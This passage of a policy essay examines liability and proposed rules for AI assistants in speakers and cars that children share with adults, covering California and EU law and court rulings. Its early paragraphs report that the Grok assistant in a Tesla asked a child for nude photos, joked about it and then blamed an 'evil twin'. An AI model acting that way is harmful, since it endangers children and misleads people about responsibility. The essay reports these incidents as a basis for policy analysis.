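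If both companies are liable, nobody has to choose between them in advance, and a family can sue without first working out whose software failed. The drawback is that a powerful company can shift the cost to the other. The Product Liability Directive stops companies from limiting what they owe an injured child, but it doesn't generally stop a large model supplier from using its contract to make a small toymaker reimburse it. The directive's protection for small businesses covers small software suppliers, not small companies that buy from large ones.

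The Tesla incident supports making both xAI and Tesla liable, because either company could have reduced the risk on its own. If Farah Nasser's account is right, Grok's request for nude photos and its jokes afterward look like failures of the assistant, which xAI was in the best position to prevent. But Tesla put Grok in a family car, let passengers use it without an account and offered them a voice whose label gave parents no warning.

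The incident happened in Canada, so neither California's laws nor Europe's apply to it. If it had happened in Los Angeles this year, AB 316 would have stopped both companies from defending themselves with the explanation Grok produced, that its "evil twin" was to blame. SB 243 requires reasonable measures to keep a companion chatbot from telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, but only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Nothing in Nasser's account suggests either company knew this before the request.

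If this happened in Berlin, with a car sold after the new directive takes effect, the family could sue either company and might persuade a court that such a request was an obvious malfunction. They would still need to show a medically recognized injury, and Nasser has described shock and anger, not an illness. Compensation law may therefore do little about the incidents parents are most likely to notice, in which an assistant says something appalling but the child seems fine.

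## What rules have been proposed for assistants that children share with adults?

A family can claim compensation only after an assistant has harmed a child. Legislators, regulators and advocacy groups have also proposed rules that would apply before any harm occurs, and most of these have a counterpart in the rules for toys. The toy rules need to be adapted for shared assistants, because adults have good reasons to want answers and features that don't suit a young child.

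| Proposal | Toy rule it borrows | What must change because adults use the product too |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safe answers until an adult unlocks more | COPPA: a child-directed service treats every user as a child | Adults need a quick way to get the full assistant |
| Duties when children are likely to use a product | EU toy safety law: makers must allow for foreseeable use and how children behave | Duties must be in proportion to the risk, since most users may be adults |
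| A child mode with a visible control | EU radio equipment rules: toy makers that certify their own products must let a parent control access | An adult must be able to leave the mode easily, and a child must not |
| Tests with children's speech before release | US toy safety law: a laboratory tests toys before sale | Tests must also count how often the product restricts adults |
| No lasting memory or recordings of unidentified speakers | COPPA: companies may not keep children's data indefinitely | Adults who identify themselves can keep their history |
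| A ban on sale | California's and New York's bans on chatbot toys | The ban must cover a feature or use by children, not the whole product |

### Child-safe answers for everyone

Britain's data protection regulator already recommends that shared speakers suit children by default, and Adam's Law lets a company treat every user as a child. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wanted the state to go further and apply the bill behind Adam's Law to all users. Such a rule would also cover the nine-year-old's visiting classmate.

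This would give adults worse answers. The children's Echo that Magid tested wouldn't discuss birth control, and an adult guest who got the same refusal from a kitchen speaker might not know how to unlock a better answer.

Letting adults lift the default restrictions easily, by voice enrollment or a button, would help. A legislature could also limit the default to a few restrictions. Blocking sexual role-play and instructions for getting drugs would barely affect most adults, whereas a full children's mode would restrict them a lot.

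### Duties based on likely use

California copied the British approach in its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the act covers a business if it is reasonable to expect people under 18 to use its online service, judged by six indicators, including whether a significant number of children routinely use it. The state argued that even ride-sharing and ticketing services could be covered.

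That breadth worries NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. It calls the act a "Speech Code" that pushes websites to work out their users' ages. But the act lets a company skip estimating ages if it gives all users the privacy protections meant for children. Unlike COPPA, the act therefore gives a company little reason to avoid learning how old its users are.

The act may still not cover kitchen speakers. Like California's law on age signals, it exempts the use of a physical product, and a speaker company could argue that talking to its device counts as such use.

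### A child mode that people can see

Adam's Law comes closest to requiring a visible child mode because it requires parental controls that families can find and use. The Assembly committee describes a June version that would also have required companies to tell a parent promptly when a child changed or disabled a control. That notice would be valuable on a speaker where children can turn off their filter by unlinking their own voices.

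In a car, the control could be an icon that stays on the screen and shows whether the children's mode is on. Farah Nasser might then have noticed that the mode was off before her son chose a new voice.

A rule that requires a visible switch for a children's mode would also have to set a standard for the mode itself, because the switch doesn't help if the mode works badly. Common Sense Media got harmful answers from the Grok app with Kids Mode on.

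### Should parents decide?

Some critics of stricter rules would rather give parents good controls and let them choose. The Reason Foundation, for instance, objects to banning toys that have parental controls. Parents know things about their own children that a legislature can't, such as whether a 12-year-old is ready for a frank answer about birth control or might have nightmares after hearing about a war.

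Few parents seem to use the parental controls they have. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's controls. The app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. Teenagers have to agree to link their accounts, though, so use is probably higher among parents of younger children.

A rough calculation for Alexa is a little more encouraging and suggests that about one in six of the children who use it have a child profile. The United States has about 50 million children under 13, and if Pew's 37% holds for all of them, around 18 million use a voice assistant. If only a quarter of those use Alexa, that is about 4.5 million children, compared with the 800,000 child profiles in the government's 2023 complaint. The survey and the complaint are from different years, so the true share could be well above or below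 one in six.

Parents also can't choose for other people's children. The classmate's parents can't access the settings on the nine-year-old's speaker and probably don't know what they are.

Parental choice is a much stronger argument for letting parents change default settings than for leaving children unprotected by default, because many families will never change the settings. Adam's Law takes roughly this position on memory and time limits.

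### Testing with children's voices

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Assembly committee, the attorneys general asked for safety tests before release and for assistants that adjust their conversations to a user's age. They also wanted outside experts to be able to test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

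Tests of an assistant in a speaker or a car would be incomplete without children's speech, which the letter doesn't mention. Speech software makes more mistakes with young children, and children don't phrase questions the way adult testers do. A useful test would include short requests, background noise, long conversations and a child who asks again after a refusal. It would also run the same requests in adult voices to find out how many adults the product restricts by mistake.

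Testers would need recordings of children, which would create another privacy risk. Synthetic voices could replace some of the recordings, and a shared laboratory could collect the rest once, with parents' consent, so that companies wouldn't each have to collect their own.

A testing rule could require new tests after any substantial modification, as Adam's Law does for risk assessments. That would be expensive for a small company whose supplier updates its model several times a year.

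### Forgetting unidentified speakers

The June version of California's bill had a more exact rule on memory than most proposals. Unless a parent agreed otherwise, a child's chatbot would have run in an "ephemeral mode", and the company would have had to permanently delete the conversation within 48 hours. The Assembly committee reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted a ban on training AI with children's conversations.

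Both ideas assume that the company knows which users are children. On a shared device, the equivalent would be to keep no history for anyone the device can't identify. Adults who enrolled their voices would keep their history, and everybody else would be treated like the classmate.

An assistant that remembers what someone says only until the conversation ends may miss signs that a child needs help, but it also keeps the child's secrets out of an account that other people can read. Forgetting after each conversation seems the better default when the assistant can't identify the speaker.

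### A ban, and Governor Newsom's veto

Unlike a ban on toys with chatbots, a ban on speakers or cars with chatbots would affect adults' products, so the nearest equivalent to a toy ban is to forbid companies from offering certain chatbots to children. California's legislature tried this in 2025 with AB 1064.

According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was foreseeably capable of:

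- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from getting help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting agreement with the child above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement above these safeguards

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI tools. He argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping them away from it wouldn't prepare them.

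Technology companies had made much the same argument. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators that general-purpose AI could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. It said ordinary diet tips might count as encouragement if the child had an eating disorder the system didn't know about. It also raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus. Other critics said companies and regulators would have to judge what is factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*.

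Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools and "other safe beneficial uses". In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. That may explain the veto, but it doesn't address the governor's objection.

The bill's definition covered only chatbots that remembered a user's details, asked unprompted questions about emotions and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have kept serving minors by removing any one of these three features, so a homework helper that never asked children how they were feeling would have been legal.

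Even so, the governor had a point about the wording. Almost any language model is "foreseeably capable" of a bad answer, as the tests of toys and of the children's version of Gemini show, so no company could have promised to meet that standard with the companion features left on. Adam's Law instead requires companies to take *reasonable measures* against a similar list of behaviors, which they can do.

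The veto also affected smart speakers, because Newsom instead signed SB 243, which exempts them. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media and other groups withdrew their support for SB 243 just before it passed. One group objected to late changes that included the speaker exemption. Adam's Law kept that exemption.

### What American courts have allowed

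The First Amendment limits all of these proposals in the United States, some much more than others. Courts have been fairly tolerant of age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. The Court held that the check burdens adults only incidentally and that adults have no constitutional right to avoid it.

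That case concerned material that is obscene for minors, which states may keep from them. An assistant's account of a war is not in that category. But lower courts have allowed laws that reach beyond pornography. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about its law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt, a technology news site, attacked the decision as the result of a moral panic.

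California's design code has had a more complicated history:

1. In 2023, a federal judge blocked the whole act before it took effect.
2. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order. It kept the block on a duty to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because that duty regulates companies' speech.
3. In March 2025, the judge blocked the whole act again.
4. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the act as a whole and on its age-estimation rule. It kept the block on limits to the use of children's data and on manipulative design, finding them too vague.

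NetChoice had asked the Ninth Circuit to reject the act as a whole, which requires evidence about everything the act covers. The court found that NetChoice hadn't supplied that evidence, but it did not decide that the act is constitutional. It added that the age-estimation rule might not restrict content, since a company can avoid the rule by protecting everyone's privacy.

Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the decision a huge win, while NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked. The provisions that survived include high-privacy default settings and signals that show children when someone is monitoring them, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The case has gone back to the lower court. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warned that the act could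 stay unenforced for some time if NetChoice renews its challenge, because the state agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice did so before.

This history suggests that a precise privacy rule, such as deletion within 48 hours, is more likely to survive in court than a duty to prevent "harmful" answers. The risk assessments in Adam's Law may also be vulnerable, because they look somewhat like the duty that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024.

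A legal requirement to give everyone child-safe answers would be the most vulnerable to a court challenge. The court was comfortable with a default that protects adults' privacy, but this default would filter what adults hear. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept books from adults because the books might corrupt children. Letting adults easily turn the filter off would reduce the burden on them, though a court might still object.

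All of this assumes that an assistant's answers count as speech. The Assembly committee's staff, who were defending a bill, argue that the state can restrict an AI system that operates on its own. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in 2024 that technology can weaken the link between an algorithm's output and a person's right to speak. But Cass Sunstein, a scholar they quote, also warns that limits on AI speech may violate the rights of people. A driver who wants a full answer would have a stronger free speech claim than the model that writes it.

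A recent case on social media feeds supports the states' position. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, describing such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge later turned down Meta, Google and TikTok as well. This reasoning might support limits on how an assistant keeps a child talking, but it is harder to apply to what the assistant says, because an answer about Hitler, for example, is harder to describe as a mirror of the child's interests.

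### Two of the proposals in the family car

Suppose a family's car gives child-safe answers until an adult unlocks fuller ones by pressing the voice button on the steering wheel. A nine-year-old says "Hey Google" and asks who Hitler was. The assistant explains that he ruled Germany, started a world war and had millions of Jews and other people murdered, but leaves out how. The nine-year-old would probably notice nothing unusual, but a 15-year-old with a history exam might, because the car would give the same short answer.

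If the driver said "Hey Google" and asked about a murder trial in the news, the assistant would give an outline and mention the button. With a child in the back, the driver might decide not to press it, a choice today's assistants don't offer.

To estimate how often this would annoy the driver, suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests come from children and that adults press the button for 80% of their own requests.

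- Adults make 950 requests, and 190 of them get the filtered assistant.
- If the filter changes one answer in 20, adults get a worse answer about 10 times.

With the same mix of users, the voice-based age check restricted only 114 requests from adults, but the button doesn't require voice analysis and is already in the car. The main expense would be software, because the carmaker must pass the button signal to its supplier and the supplier must act on it.

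The second proposal, forgetting unidentified speakers, could use the same button. Within 48 hours, the car would delete any conversation that began with "Hey Google" rather than the button, and it would carry nothing from that conversation into the next one. The assistant couldn't continue the nine-year-old's dragon story the next morning, and a driver who never pressed the button would have to keep telling it their favorite radio station or restaurant. But the child's name, school and worries would not build up in the driver's account.

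The supplier would lose recordings that could help it understand children better. Parents would have two days to save a conversation they wanted to complain about. Two days would have been enough for Nasser in Toronto, who questioned Grok as soon as she had parked, but not for a parent who hears about a bad answer a week later.
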